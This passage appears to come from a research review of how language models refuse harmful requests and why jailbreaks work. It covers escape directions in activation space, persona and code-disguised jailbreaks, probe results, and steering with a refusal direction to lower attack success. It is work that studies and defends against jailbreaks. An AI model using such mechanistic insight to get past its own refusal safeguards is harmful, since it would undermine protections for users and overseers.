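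The theorem addresses whether escape directions exist, but not how large they are. If training reduced the 0.5 in the example to 0.0001, the escape direction would still be nonzero, but the same shift in the decision would need a change of 50,000 in $x_2$. An attacker is also limited to changes that real tokens can produce. The theory assumes that the model still recognises the harm, so it describes persona jailbreaks better than requests disguised as code. Either a better loss or more varied refusals could shrink an escape direction, so its existence isn't evidence that susceptibility comes from the objective rather than the data, or the reverse.

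### What probes and interventions can establish

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, for example, the monitor separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, yet adding the same harm signal to the activations could not restore refusal selectively. The best settings made the model refuse 71% to 83% of harmful prompts under attack, but also 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

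Interventions are stronger evidence because they change the model's behavior, but their effects can be hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction at the layers where it was largest in Qwen after SFT. WildJailbreak's success rate fell from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy on the knowledge questions also fell, from 59.0% to 30.0%, so some of the apparent safety gain may have come from general damage to the model. In Gemma, the same kind of change lowered attack success less but left accuracy about the same, which is more convincing evidence that the direction itself affects refusal.

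Even a clean intervention on a finished model can't show which part of training produced the mechanism. The heads that suppress refusal in Yin's reasoning models could come from a reward that ignored safety or from reasoning examples that contained no refusals. Researchers could find out more by training copies of one model, each with a single change, and measuring recognition of harm as well as refusal. If adding refusals of code-disguised requests raised both recognition and refusal for new requests of that kind, the original data would have failed to teach the model that such requests were harmful. If only refusal rose, the model would already have recognised the harm, and the new examples would have taught it to act on that. If a new loss on the old data achieved the same result, the added examples weren't necessary.
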